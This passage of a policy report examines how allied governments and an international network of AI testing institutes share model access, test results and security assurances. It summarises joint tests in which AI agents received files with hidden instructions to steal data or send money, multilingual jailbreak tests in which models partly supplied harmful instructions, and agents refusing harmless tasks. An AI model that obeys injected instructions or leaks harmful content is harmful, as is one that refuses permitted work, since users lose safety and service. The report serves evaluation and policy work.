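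Secure buildings may be the easiest assurance for a close ally to give. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights set out five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, and the report concluded that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. An intelligence agency's data centre in Britain might well be safer than the commercial one where the model normally runs.

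Limits on onward sharing are more awkward, particularly for the EU. ENISA's staff come from many countries, each of which vets its own citizens, and the agency exists largely to pass warnings to 27 member states. If it could show Mythos's findings only to a few named people, the access would be much less useful. A workable rule would have to keep the model in one room but let ENISA share the warnings it produces.

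Companies, like governments, can give assurances. In 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed equipment made by China's Huawei and sold its Chinese investments, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The two companies also signed a security agreement drawn up with their governments. In 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

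On 15 November 2026 in San Francisco, nine partners, including Britain, Australia, the UAE, Singapore and Israel, joined the United States in a declaration under Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership. They agreed that protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and transfer to hostile actors is "a shared endeavor", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signatory promises to supply anything. The declaration is not binding, and Key4biz's *Prende vita la "dichiarazione di San Francisco" sulla corsa all'AI* warns that European governments could coordinate restrictions without getting equivalent guarantees of access. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners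 sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The same day, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the UAE, with exceptions for certain US-related companies in Singapore and for preapproved organisations in the UAE. Chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorised" status open to designers in closer allies. The rule tightened access for companies in all three countries, whose governments had just promised to guard the technology.

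The rule also asks for assurances from data centres in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a centre will provide companies based in China or another restricted country with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must assume that it will exceed this threshold for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

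Washington has good reason to ask allies for assurances, given the allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, helped restricted chips reach China. But it offers none in return. In July the Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". An ally that opens its customer lists and changes its criminal law could reasonably ask for a notice period before Washington withdraws access.

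## What distrust does to multilateral AI safety institutions

Government AI testers from nine countries and the EU have worked together since November 2024, through a change of American administration and the restrictions of 2026. They have mostly tested publicly available models, which takes much less trust than examining unreleased ones.

### The network of testing institutes

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the international network of AI safety institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed its founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the last spot, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

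The members first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, and the network planned to work on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

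In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator, and its government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development".

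The United States is still a member of the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. It takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, though few would say so in a press release about measurement.

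In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. But members had not agreed on how much information evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By the time they met in Seoul that July, they had completed their first full guidance document, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

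### What the joint tests found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public question sets. The scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points even on primary-school maths problems, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software had extracted the final answer differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

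In the pilot, Llama scored 82.7 on a reading test when the American institute ran it and 73.3 when the British institute did, mainly because the Americans had put more work into the model's instructions. The institutes learned almost nothing new about Llama, and hadn't expected to. But the pilot showed that two governments could disagree about how capable a model is simply because they had tested it differently.

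In early 2025, Singapore led the next exercise, which examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. These findings are only indicative, because the institutes used results from one run per language and had few people to check the answers.

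The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but came with a file that contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, so not every failure was dangerous.

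The researchers also used AI models to judge the agents. The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that relied only on an AI judge could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia also tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises, varying the computing budget, tools, instructions and other settings. The choice of exercises affected the success rate far more than any of these. Letting a model generate more than about a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) made little difference.

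None of this testing required a developer to share an unreleased model. Most of it used models that anyone could download. The fraud and data-leak tests used one closed model as an agent and another as a judge, but Seah and colleagues describe no special access to either, and ordinary internet access would probably have been enough.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the multilingual and agent tests. The new administration may have lost interest, or the American institute may have been too busy with the reorganisation that turned it into CAISI in June 2025. The other members still used code that CAISI had published in the hacking tests.

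### How distrust spreads through a group

A government that shares a secret with a group has to trust every member. Suppose it sends a report to nine partners, each with a 98% chance of protecting it. If leaks are independent, the chance that all nine protect it is about 83%. If one partner has only an 80% chance, the group's chance falls to about 68%. Sharing with the group is then riskier than sharing with its least trusted member alone, so the government may have to remove more from a group report than from one sent only to that member.

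The network's record fits this prediction but doesn't prove it. Members readily exchanged code and logs from tests of public models, and no joint test involved a secret model or an unpublished way to bypass a model's safeguards. But the network chose Llama and well-known school maths problems in 2024, when relations were good and the United States chaired it. The institutes were also trying to agree on methods, which was easier with a model that everyone could obtain.

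Members also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to distrust of one another. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute, in a paper for the Seoul meeting, argued for as much openness as possible, but with "selective disclosure" of details about jailbreaks and about biological and cyber tests. The institute wanted to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of the data that developers use to train new models, because a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested.

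Distrust might also push sensitive work out of a group and into pairs of close allies. The American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, a month after the network's first meeting. But they had agreed to work together that April, before the network existed, so sensitive testing began in a pair and stayed there. That arrangement was not secure either, since Britain temporarily lost its access in September 2026.

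A member that controls access to the models might be able to control what the group works on. The network dropped "safety" from its name six months after the United States dropped it from the name of its own institute, and announced the change after a meeting the United States hosted. NIST says the meeting's conclusions reflect many of CAISI's own efforts. The network also designed its 2026 guidance to complement a NIST document.

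However, Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name before the Americans did, and it may have wanted the change too. The other members chose the subjects of the multilingual and agent tests and went ahead without the United States. The tests needed no access from the US government, so Washington could not have stopped them by withholding it.

American influence on the network probably comes more from CAISI's technical work and the other members' wish to keep the United States involved than from control over models. That wish may also affect which subjects members raise. The Seoul meeting came only weeks after the US government had cut foreigners off from two leading models, yet UK AISI's account of the meeting covers only evaluation methods. The members may have discussed the cut-off privately or considered it a matter for ministers.

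### Which institutions need trust

| Institution | What participants share | Trust needed | American role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence and expert comments | Very little | No nominated expert |
| UN Global Dialogue | Policy positions | Very little | Took part at working level |
| G20 | Common principles, if members agree | Little | Trump opposed global regulation |
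| Testing network | Methods, code and results | Moderate | Member |
| G7 | Political commitments, possibly incident reports | Moderate to high | Member |
| Joint pre-release testing | Unreleased models and their flaws | High | Home of the main developers, able to restrict access |

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Governments asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent experts decide what it contains. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel, which gives technical comments, but the governments do not have to endorse the conclusions or hand over secrets.

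Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The number fell to 29 for the second because the United States declined to take part, as Bengio confirmed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Israel and most of the large EU countries among the nominating countries, along with China, India and Saudi Arabia. The EU, the UN and the OECD also nominated members.

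The American withdrawal seems to have done little harm to the report. Researchers at American universities helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. Its main weakness is that it can only summarise what others have found, so it will contain less if developers and testing institutes publish less. It is also slow. The second edition appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

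The UN has set up a similar body with a broader membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

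The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke at the Dialogue about adoption and economic growth. Governments need very little trust to attend such a meeting, but they need some common purpose, and theirs was limited. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

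The G7 is small enough for more sensitive exchanges. Delegates at its June 2026 summit in Evian discussed sharing information about AI incidents and a "trusted partners" scheme, but neither discussion seems to have led to an agreement. Tanner and colleagues add that the leaders' statements did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's system for companies to report how they manage AI risks. Its members had updated that system only a month earlier.

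Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and Russia, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham says Britain can be an "honest broker" and that this effort will be the main focus of the presidency, according to LBC. Trump, who dismisses worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

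Consent is a bigger problem for Burnham's proposal than trust. A government can sign a statement of principles without sharing secrets, but G20 statements normally need every member's agreement, so Washington could block one. The other members could go ahead anyway, as they did in November 2025, when the Johannesburg summit adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. Principles agreed that way might guide the signatories' own regulators and purchasing, but they would do little to restrain the American companies that build most frontier models, except where those companies want to sell in the signatories' markets.

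### Which safety work allies can share

Research on cooperation between rivals gives a rough guide to which kinds of safety work are safest to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies four risks of joint work: strengthening the rival, exposing secrets, making AI more capable everywhere, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

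The paper uses these dangers to compare four areas of research. It considers verification and the writing of common procedures easier to share. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Writing common procedures mostly records what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is harder because a rival can use the same computers for other purposes. Evaluation is also harder because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test can make the model more useful elsewhere. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

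These rankings are based on expert judgement rather than experiments, and they need some adjustment for allies. Washington has much less reason to fear that Britain will sabotage shared software or use a testing method to overtake American companies, but it still has reason to fear leaks. Britain has to consider whether it could lose access to the model if it reports a flaw.

| Type of work | Main danger between allies | Whom to share it with |
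|---|---|---|
| Incident report formats | Very little | Anyone |
| General evaluation methods | Developers train on the test questions | Anyone, with some questions held back |
| Verification tools | Exposure of hardware or security details | Anyone for the design, few for the details |
| Completed incident reports | Exposure of a victim's weak points | The affected governments first |
| Unfixed flaws in a particular model | Attackers use the flaw, or the supplier withdraws the model | The developer and a few testers |

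Governments can agree on a form for reporting incidents without revealing any information. The form could cover when the developer noticed the problem, which systems the agent reached and which governments the developer has told. OpenAI's slow warning to Australia suggests that these details would be useful. The rivals paper points out that countries would also have to define an incident and decide who receives which details. Governments could settle all this before the next break-in, while none of them has an incident to conceal.

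General evaluation methods probably rank higher as a topic for cooperation among allies than among rivals. The network has shared its methods for two years without any publicly known harm. Members can publish how they choose tests, measure uncertainty and check an AI judge's decisions, while withholding instructions that bring out dangerous abilities. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members also seek agreement on safety frameworks, which are companies' plans for managing serious risks. This would also need little trust, because companies publish these frameworks.

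Verification could directly help with distrust between allies. If UK AISI tests a model and the developer later says it has released the same one, a reliable technical check could confirm this without giving Britain the weights. Researchers could also find ways to prove that a published test result is accurate, so that an ally doesn't have to take an American agency's word for it. They can develop these tools openly and pay outsiders to look for hidden weaknesses. But the methods are still immature, so allies have fewer finished tools to share for verification than for evaluation.

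Details of an unfixed flaw should go to very few people. A government could tell the whole network that a model has a serious flaw and how urgently users should act, but send the working attack only to the developer and a few testers. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, everyone can have the details. Even a vague warning may help attackers by showing them where to look, so the warning would sometimes have to wait until the fix is ready.

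### Three ways to build an institution

The most ambitious design is an international testing body that depends on American participation. The US government and American developers would agree to give testers from member countries access to unreleased models on common terms. It is the only one of the three designs that would let a large group of countries examine the most capable models before release. Chatham House argued in July 2026 that serious global cooperation on AI risks is a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies.

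But Washington could stop the work whenever it liked. Members who feared this might avoid subjects that annoyed the White House, which would make the body less useful even if Washington never stopped its work. After the way Washington treated Britain in September 2026, a larger and less trusted group would have little reason to expect better treatment.

Allies have good reasons to seek American participation in a multilateral body, but not to make its whole budget and programme depend on the United States. Supporters can argue that each ally would otherwise have to negotiate alone, from a weaker position. American officials who work with foreign testers might also defend them in Washington, as the NSA's director did for New Zealand in the 1980s.

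Other governments could instead build a body that works without the United States. They could pool their testers, compare results on released models and warn each other about incidents. The network's multilingual and agent tests already resemble this. Chatham House suggests that middle powers use the UN's Global Dialogue as a foundation for closer cooperation among themselves.

This body might spend its time on the wrong models. The open-weight models in the network's 2025 hacking tests did very badly on the harder set. UK AISI made its more alarming discoveries in 2026 with much stronger models, and for the Zero Energy test it used versions without their usual cyber safeguards. An institution that could examine only weaker or better-protected models might give governments false confidence.

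However, many dangers appear only after release. Australia had to deal with an agent already active on the internet, whatever earlier tests had found. Attackers can also use open-weight models, so those models deserve testing even if they are months behind. The body could use released American models as an ordinary customer, though another order like the June directive would end that access too. The body would give its members a useful minimum but could not replace pre-release testing.

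Governments could organise their cooperation in layers, so that public science continues when they stop sharing access to models. Any country could join the outer layer, which would cover evaluation methods, formats for reporting incidents, and reports on published evidence. China already takes part in one such report, the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group would test released models together and exchange completed incident reports. The most sensitive work, on unreleased models and unfixed flaws, would stay with pairs or small clubs of governments.

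For this to work, the outer layers must not depend on the inner one for money, staff or permission to publish. The small clubs would also need to share their findings with the outer layers on a fixed timetable, for example 90 days after a developer has fixed a fault. Otherwise participants in the public layer would gradually have nothing important left to discuss.

Dividing cooperation into layers could also make it easier for Washington to withdraw model access. If the other layers continue, a cut-off does less visible damage, and American officials can still cite their membership of the network as evidence of cooperation. Allies might do better to link the layers, so that a government that withholds models also loses the joint research.

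That threat would probably be weak. The United States missed two of the network's three joint tests and declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, apparently without much regret. It can also read whatever the others publish. If the allies stopped their public work in protest, they would mostly hurt themselves. The layers would preserve methods and working relationships until access returned, though they would not prevent a cut-off. This would help much more in a break of a few weeks than in one of several years, because testers who never see the newest models gradually lose track of what those models can do.

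The existing institutions resemble these layers, but too many of them rely on UK AISI. It coordinates the network, runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and is the main foreign tester of unreleased American models. If it had to choose between keeping its access to those models and publishing something the US government disliked, the pressure could affect all three jobs. Singapore has led joint tests, so it could take over coordinating the network, and Mila could run the report's secretariat alone.
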